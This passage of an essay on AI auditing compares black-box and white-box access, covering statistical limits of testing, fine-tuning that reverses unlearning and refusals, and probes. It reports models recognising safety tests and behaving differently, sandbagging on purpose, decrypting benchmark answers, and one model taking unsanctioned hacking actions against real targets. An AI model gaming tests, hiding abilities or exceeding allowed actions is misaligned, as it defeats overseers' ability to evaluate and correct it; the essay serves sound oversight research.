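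Finally, black-box audits offer little help with repairs. They give the developer examples of failures to train on, but training on them may leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil answers that repairs are an engineer's job. An auditor who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. This is a good reason to keep the two jobs apart but not to limit auditors' access, since an auditor could trace a fault to its cause, report it and leave the developer to fix it.

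### Hiring algorithms and general models

Much of this disagreement comes from having different systems in mind. Suppose an employer has used the same program to score 50,000 job applicants. An auditor can calculate how often it selected people from each group, and next year's applicants will probably resemble this year's. For finding out whether the program favours some groups, its internal reasoning hardly matters, and O'Neil's approach works better than testing it with invented applications.

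People can type anything into a general chatbot, however, and they find new uses for it after its release. Usage records show only what people have tried so far, and before release there are no records of public use. A rare failure may also matter more than the average answer, and attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues are right that auditors of such a system must choose among inputs without knowing which will matter.

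Even hiring records have gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses New York City's Local Law 144 as a case study. Since 2023, the law has barred employers from using automated tools to help decide on hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. The city's rules call for historical data and allow test data, such as invented applications, only when there is too little historical data. But auditors may not infer a candidate's race or sex when the records lack it, so that part of the analysis excludes candidates who did not state it. Employers may also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose doing so.

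*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about a system's failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover unless somebody collected it from the start. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before release cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social settings, but that audits after release also have problems. For example, people may make a model look unsafe by using it incorrectly.

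O'Neil's audits use companies' records of real decisions as well as queries. These records are closer to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Her success with them is a good argument for giving auditors such records, but a weaker one for limiting auditors to queries.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur defend queries more directly in an October 2024 paper. Cen was at Stanford and Alur at MIT, and MIT programmes partly funded the work, so researchers with MIT ties contributed to both sides of this debate. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure before training and the finished model. Auditors can learn how the released system behaves only from the finished model, because the same data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors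 should always have at least black-box access to the finished model.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part. Black-box testing has advantages. Auditors don't need to see trade secrets or private data, and they can test situations that have not yet arisen and so don't appear in historical records. They can use the same test on different systems, and can keep using it after a developer changes a model's architecture. Black-box tests also cost less and require less technical skill, so auditors can repeat them often.

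Cen and Alur add that AI systems suit this kind of test better than people do. Recruiters who know that an auditor is watching can hide their real preferences, while an auditor can query a program again and again. They write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is reasonable for a fixed formula that scores job applications, but much less so for a model that can detect when someone is testing it. They list a related problem for future work, which is how to make sure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

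Companies have their own reasons to prefer black-box audits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal what developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or why a system turned down a particular person. Auditors often need further information to answer these questions. The two papers' main conclusions are compatible, because black-box access can be the minimum an audit needs without being enough. The papers differ more in emphasis. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the entire training pipeline, because those who have to check many systems can't tailor their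 methods to each one. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases that need more scrutiny than such standard checks provide.

### Who has to prove what

To decide how much further access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough. For a hiring tool f, the requirement could be that g(f) is zero or less, where

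g(f) = |s₁ − s₂| − η

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of applicants the tool selects from two groups, and η is the largest gap the auditor will accept.

Suppose η is 5 percentage points, and the employer provides records for 100 applicants from each group. The tool selected 30 from one group and 20 from the other. The 10-point gap exceeds η, but with so few records its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the auditor can reject neither compliance nor noncompliance. The tool therefore passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points, and the tool fails under both presumptions.

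What auditors presume affects how much companies want to disclose. If auditors presume compliance, an employer with a biased tool benefits from handing over as few records as possible. If they presume the opposite, an employer with a fair tool has a reason to hand over more. New York's rules ask for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption to use. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce a significant result, except by chance.

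O'Neil's battery of tests also needs a statistical correction. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags a fair system 5% of the time, the system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Cen and Alur warn about this problem, which is worse when auditors don't know in advance how many tests they will run. They also suggest choosing each query based on earlier answers, so that auditors learn more from the same number of queries.

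### What 10,000 clean tests allow

For a general model, an auditor may need to know that a serious failure almost never happens. Suppose the auditor draws n inputs at random from the uses the model will meet and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

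If an auditor runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were any higher, the auditor would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million similar uses |
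|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | about 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | about 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Whether 30,000 failures are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company might tolerate 30,000 clumsy summaries, but not 30,000 sets of working instructions for a poison. The auditor would need 300 million tests without any poison instructions, three times the number of uses, to lower the bound for that failure to one in 100 million uses.

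The bound may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor notices every failure. The 10,000 prompts might consist of 100 questions, each worded in 100 slightly different ways. If the model always treats the different wordings alike, the auditor has effectively run 100 tests, and the bound is 3 in 100. If the auditor notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles. This matters for models trained with RLHF, whose mistakes may be the kind that people tend to miss.

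Above all, the bound applies only to uses like those in the sample. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers whenever a prompt contains a certain odd string of characters, which ordinary users type once in a million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including the string. Ordinary use would cause about 100 failures in 100 million conversations, well within the bound. But the bound doesn't cover a person who discovers the string and can use it to get a dangerous answer every time.

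Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. One such assumption is that the queries are a random sample of typical use. This suits the hiring tool fairly well but does not hold when someone is deliberately looking for failures. Auditors therefore have to look for failures deliberately too, and access to gradients and fine-tuning gives them more ways to do so.

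### Models that recognise tests

Even a representative sample is misleading if the model behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being tested. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or appear better behaved than it is, to improve its chances of release or avoid further training.

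Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. In 10,000 tests, the auditor would see about 5 failures, instead of the 100 they would see if the model recognised none. If the model recognised every test, the auditor would see no failures, however many tests they ran.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the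 Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the lab Neo Research found the same ability in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

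A model can suspect a test without changing what it does, so the 96% figure does not measure how wrong the results are. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to this by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, Anthropic's judge linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it changed it for better or worse.

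In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was small and used only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

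OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

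These two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added revealed the test but also hinted that it was about behaviour, and that hint may have caused the drop in cheating. If so, auditors need to know what a model believes they are measuring, as well as whether it suspects a test. They also cannot assume that awareness of a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more capable. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In *Evaluation Awareness*, IAPS warns that a misaligned model could have tampered with its own test, because developers used Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them.

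Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators not to dismiss misbehaviour just because the model claimed to be in a simulation. They studied Claude Mythos 5 after a hacking exercise that UK AISI ran in July 2026 with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the researchers recreated the exercise in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

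Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the test. Both explanations predict the same outputs during a test, so an auditor who sees only those outputs cannot tell which is right. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that early versions of Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

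Evaluators increasingly admit this limit. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. UK AISI says its own tests are limited by evaluation awareness and by the small number of scenarios it can try. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether staged temptations, such as the one peralice used, provide any meaningful evidence.

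Auditors with access to a model's internal activity can look there for unspoken awareness of being tested. They can also compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Records of real use avoid much of the problem because they don't come from tests. O'Neil did not mention this advantage of her method in 2024. But the records become available only after people start using the model, and outsiders can see them only if the developer shares them.

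## Searching for failures with gradients and fine-tuning

With access to a model's weights, an auditor can calculate where to look for failures, change the model's internal activations, or train it a little further to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues argue that these methods are better at finding problems than querying alone, even in a product that the public will only be able to query.

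### What a gradient adds

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether tiny changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for something else. Let S(x) be how strongly the classifier favours the wrong label for image x. For a small change δ,

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + g · δ

where g is the gradient. It has one number for each colour value in the image, which is how fast S rises as that value increases. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every slope has a size of 0.001, and the auditor moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises S, then S rises by about 1.5. Moving the values by the same amount in random directions typically changes S by only about 0.004, because most of the effects cancel out.

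An auditor with the weights can compute all of g in one backward pass through the network. An auditor with only black-box access could estimate it by changing one value at a time, but would need about 150,000 queries. Smarter sampling methods need fewer queries but give a rougher estimate.

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because text is discrete. A word can't be moved slightly from "cat" toward "dog" the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 pieces. Researchers can partly work around this by treating the choice of words as continuous during the search and converting the result back into real words, or by using the gradient to suggest promising word changes and then testing them.

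### Changing the model instead of the input

In a latent-space attack, the auditor alters the model's activations as it processes a text, without changing the text. Activations can change by any amount, so the auditor can use gradients on them directly. Casper and colleagues expect such attacks to expose some failures that are hard to reach through text, such as backdoors, because a model's internal representations of concepts are more abstract than words. Withstanding these attacks is reassuring, but a model that fails them may never fail in use, because the altered activations may not match any text a user could type. In early 2024, the evidence that models resistant to latent-space attacks also tend to resist ordinary ones came from image models.

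Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It can show whether training meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, or to remove dangerous knowledge, has only hidden an ability the model still has.

### Are black-box attacks just weaker versions?

Casper and colleagues claim that many black-box attacks are "simply indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones". Some estimate gradients from large numbers of queries. Others use gradients to build an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, a method that had produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with the real gradients can search more directly for the weaknesses that outsiders would find in these ways. But the second method also supports the case for black-box audits, because an auditor without the weights can borrow attacks from open models too.

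The paper concedes that some black-box methods, including evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, are competitive, particularly against language models. Some of the most effective attacks use prompts that people wrote or helped to write. But it argues that gradient searches find different failures, often strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think of trying. This is a good reason to use both kinds of method, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's heading that white-box attacks are "more effective and efficient". The evidence supports that heading better for images than for text.

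### Sixty-five models trained to forget

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators can alter a model to predict how it will respond to attacks they have not seen. Hadfield-Menell was again the last author. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight unlearning methods. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had published, making 65 in total.

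They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input. Of the other six, which the researchers call tampering, two changed the model's activations, one removed its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on unrelated text from Wikipedia. After each attack, they measured the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

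A model can do badly on these questions because it has become bad at everything, so the researchers scored unlearning as

score = (drop in biology − drop in general ability) / (largest possible drop in biology)

Llama began at 70%, so the largest possible drop was 45 points. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered biology performance by 44 points and general ability by about 1, which gives a score of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

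| Unlearning method | Score | Biology accuracy | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR resisted best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently. Che and colleagues report that within 16 steps (each one adjustment of the weights), fine-tuning undid every method that preserved general ability. An appendix also lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

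For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers restored at least as much accuracy as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Accuracy after fine-tuning was therefore usually a conservative estimate of what an unseen prompt could restore, but not a guaranteed upper limit. The 65 results are also weaker evidence than 65 independent tests would be, because all the models came from one original and many were successive versions of each other.

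The estimate could be far too cautious. Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge in the models from both top methods, but the best input attack gained 2 points against one and 14 against the other. An auditor who only fine-tuned the models would not have learned which was safer to offer as a black box.

Other kinds of tampering were more useful for comparing models. Changing activations, removing weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst input attack modestly raised the prediction's correlation with the outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. The five input attacks mostly succeeded on the same models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Prompts that look very different may therefore exploit similar weaknesses, which somewhat undercuts the argument that auditors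 need gradient searches for variety.

Success on WMDP-Bio was mostly a weak predictor of results on a different test, the institute's own biology questions. The team also attacked eight models trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two.

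### Does fine-tuning recover knowledge or teach it?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a model's score might rise after fine-tuning because the auditor has just taught it something. Two of them, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, had also worked on Che's study, and a third, Xander Davies, was a central writer of the RLHF paper.

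One test used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors. Phi-1.5, a small model released before these authors were invented, could not have known the answers. Yet after fine-tuning on some of the questions, it did significantly better on the others. It must have learned something about how the questions were written, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model had kept the knowledge.

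The result also depends on how answers are scored. After fine-tuning, unlearned models generally regained their old accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored them by which letter, A to D, they ranked highest. Some models did not regain it when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the full text of each answer.

Searches for prompts have the same problem. One earlier study optimised a prompt of 100 word pieces, and a model using it scored about 55% on the biology test. With a vocabulary of 32,000, such a prompt can hold 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. Recording the correct choice for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore in principle have contained the answers, though this calculation doesn't show that it did.

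The test, WMDP-Bio, is flawed because a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the recoveries in Che's study were well above that, between 57% and 71%. TAR's rise to 36% is much weaker evidence of recovered knowledge, and better guessing could explain part of the gain from a single step.

*Deep Ignorance* also provides the comparison needed for this dispute, a model that never learned the material. The researchers filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then fine-tuned two groups of models on Wikipedia text: these filtered models, and others that had seen the biology and then gone through circuit breaking, another name for representation rerouting. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, while circuit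 breaking quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text evidently did not teach the filtered models the answers, so it probably uncovered knowledge that the other models still had.

The filtered models also held up well against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers. This suggests that auditors should record both whether an ability returns and how much training that takes. Recovery within a few steps points to hidden knowledge, but if the ability returns only after thousands of steps on the relevant papers, the model may have learned it from them.

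Latent-space attacks gave a less clear result. They raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but did not work when the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the gains came from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, an auditor could have reported dangerous knowledge in a model that lacked it. Finding no dangerous knowledge can also mislead an auditor, because the filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

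### Replications and an exception

Later studies mostly agree that unlearning is easy to reverse. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five common methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that much of the knowledge returned, in most cases even after harmless retraining. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced a new method, but neither that method nor the older ones withstood fine-tuning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes earlier work concluding that unlearning, like ordinary safety training, mainly hides knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the standard gradient-guided prompt search reportedly fails against methods such as RMU, which fine-tuning reverses, so an auditor who only searched for prompts might pass models that had been unlearned this way.

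*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, across 50 runs, fine-tuning could usually reverse unlearning that had damaged the model's general performance, but not unlearning that had left it intact. Damage of as little as 0.1% could be enough to make the unlearning reversible. If this holds up, easy reversal comes from careless methods rather than from unlearning itself.

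Outside tests of such claims are worth waiting for. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred. Casper co-wrote both *TamperBench* and the review.

*TamperBench* tests whether tampering can overcome a model's refusals, rather than whether it can restore missing knowledge. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five with added defences, and rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful they were. Tampering could raise every model's score above 0.74 while reducing its accuracy on a general test by no more than a tenth. Limited trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93. The limit on lost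 accuracy matters because a badly damaged model might agree to help with a crime but be little use. Without the limit, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

### Abilities that a model hides

Fine-tuning may also help with sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify which models were sandbagging. Without gradients or training, it classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. When it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

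Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full ability. But it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training on other tests did not work. The researchers also warn that models trained to use a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

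*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted way of recovering hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that editing a model's activations to match those of an honest model works as well as fine-tuning. This method also requires white-box access, and the paper leaves open where an auditor of a real system would find an honest model to copy.

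### When failures in an altered model matter

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so tests on the original version are not enough. Che and colleagues point out that Meta reported no tampering tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment has to include changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

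In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm an altered gpt-oss could do by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. This result contributed to the decision to release the models.

A closed model needs similar tests if customers can fine-tune it. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to fine-tuning were correlated in commercial models, though with few data points. But the company still controls the model, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that the company could reapply unlearning after each customer's training with little compute. It could also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new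 customers in May 2026 and will stop existing ones from starting new training in January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page.

Companies can't rule out the theft of a closed model's weights. A thief could then do everything the auditor did, so the auditor's results matter more when a theft is more likely or could cause more harm.

If nobody outside the company can alter a model, the results of fine-tuning it matter only for what they show about the unaltered version. Che and colleagues defend such tests by comparing them to designing buildings to bear several times the expected load. But a heavier load is more of the same stress, while fine-tuning is a different kind of stress from a prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the two may work through different mechanisms. In their experiments, nearly every usable model failed the fine-tuning test, including one that input attacks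 hardly affected. If outsiders can't alter the model, a failure after fine-tuning is a good reason to search harder for prompts that have the same effect, but isn't enough on its own to justify blocking a release.

Sandbagging is different, because a model that hides an ability could use it after release without anyone altering the model. An auditor who fine-tunes the model to measure that ability therefore learns about the product itself.

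Outside auditors can run these tests only if a developer lets them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning among the kinds of access that more comprehensive assessments need, but says outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

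## Reading a model's internal representations

Auditors with access to a model's weights can also study its internal activations without attacking or retraining it. Querying a model can reveal failures but can't prove that none exist, and Casper and colleagues see studying activations as a way around this limit. If auditors understood the computations behind a model's answers, they could predict how it would respond to whole classes of input, including inputs nobody has tried.

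### How auditors read activations

A language model splits text into word pieces and, at each of its layers, represents each piece as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are called activations, and an auditor can sometimes read them almost directly. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. A model's last step converts the final layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The researchers applied this step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In a model whose secret word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

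Most concepts don't match a single word, so auditors often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. The simplest kind is

P(property) = sigmoid(w · a + b)

The auditor fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, then tests the probe on examples left out of the fit. Another method finds a direction for a concept by subtracting one average activation from another. For example, the auditor can subtract the average for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones, then score a new activation for honesty by how far it points in the resulting direction.

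Both methods require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few parts:

a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the f's to zero for any one text. An AI model then usually writes a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it.

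These methods measure what the activations contain. To find out whether the model uses it, the auditor has to intervene. If d is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, then

a′ = a − (a · d)d

removes the part of a that lies along d and leaves the rest alone. The auditor puts a′ in place of a and lets the model finish its answer. If the answer changes, and removing equally large parts in other directions has no such effect, the concept probably helped to produce it. Auditors can also add a multiple of d, which researchers call steering.

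### Can a probe rule out sycophancy?

Casper and colleagues give an example of what such tools might offer. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when users say they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for signs of pandering. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal representations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot reliably doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

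The reasoning is sound in principle, because the model computes its answer from its activations. If all the activations in one layer, taken together, contain no information about the user's politics, later layers cannot respond to it. An auditor might collect 1,000 conversations, half with each kind of user, train a probe on 800 and test it on the other 200. Accuracy of 95% would mean the activations carry the information, while 50% would be no better than guessing.

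A failed probe is still only weak evidence that the information is absent. With 200 test conversations, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 57%, so the probe might be picking up a faint signal. The information may also be in a different layer, or in a pattern the probe can't detect. Suppose two of the activation values are each +1 or −1 at random, except that they always match for conservative users and always differ for liberal ones. Together they reveal the user's politics perfectly, yet the best-fitting linear probe gives every user a 50% probability of being conservative. A more flexible probe would find the pattern, but nobody can try every possible classifier.

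The example also sets a condition that a competent chatbot will rarely meet. If users state their politics and the chatbot can repeat them when asked, its activations must contain that information, so a probe should find it whether or not the chatbot is sycophantic. The test makes more sense for things users have not said, such as politics that a model might infer from their writing style.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it represents. A chatbot could represent a user as conservative and still give everyone the same answer about taxes. To check, the auditor could intervene on the direction that encodes politics and see whether the answer changes. For this question, the auditor could also run a simpler test without access to the internals, by swapping "conservative" for "liberal" in the prompt and comparing the answers. But that test covers only the prompts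 the auditor tries.

### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment that varied auditors' access is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which only the team with black-box access failed to find the model's secret objective. The result fits the case for white-box access but doesn't show how much reading activations helped, partly because the other three teams also had the training data.

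Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. The exercise also had no harmless models as decoys. Taylor and colleagues included some in their own contest at the UK AI Security Institute because auditors who know that a model is hiding something cannot mistakenly flag a harmless one.

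The 2025 study also introduced a technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may bring out knowledge that the model conceals when it responds as an assistant. The technique does not involve activations, and it did well in later comparisons.

### A probe that the auditors did not trust

In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest, the auditors misjudged four of the five models before they were allowed to train the models. They had 160 person-hours for this phase and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. To train the probes, they told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and recorded its activations.

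One of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tests. It was the only model to which the probes gave clearly raised deception scores across many of those tests. But its transcripts looked innocent and prompting brought out little hidden ability, and the auditors trusted this evidence more than the probes. They estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and recommended it as the only model fit for deployment. They put the chance that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging above 90%. One of those three was a copy of the small model they used as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing.

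In hindsight the auditors should have given the probes more weight, but they had reasons for doubt. Two models had learned to overuse double negatives and to repeat multiple-choice options, and both habits set off the probes. A third, harmless model looked suspicious only because the auditors had compared its scores with a small sample of ordinary chats. A larger and more varied sample removed the effect. Cedar's deception scores in noughts and crosses tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

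The probes failed on the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. When the auditors told Oak to do badly, its deception scores did not rise, so they disregarded the scores. This kind of check can stop auditors from relying on a broken probe, but it doesn't fix the probe.

After the contest, Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on both sandbaggers. Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But the strongest feature in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, had a label about explaining why a model cannot fulfil an unethical request, even though the model had not openly refused anything. The researchers could not agree on how useful autoencoders would have been to auditors who didn't already know which models were sandbagging.

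The contest gives some support to white-box methods, since the probes pointed to a sandbagger that black-box methods missed. But the rules favoured the probes, because the team that prepared the models could train them to defeat black-box methods but not white-box ones.

### Black-box and white-box tools compared

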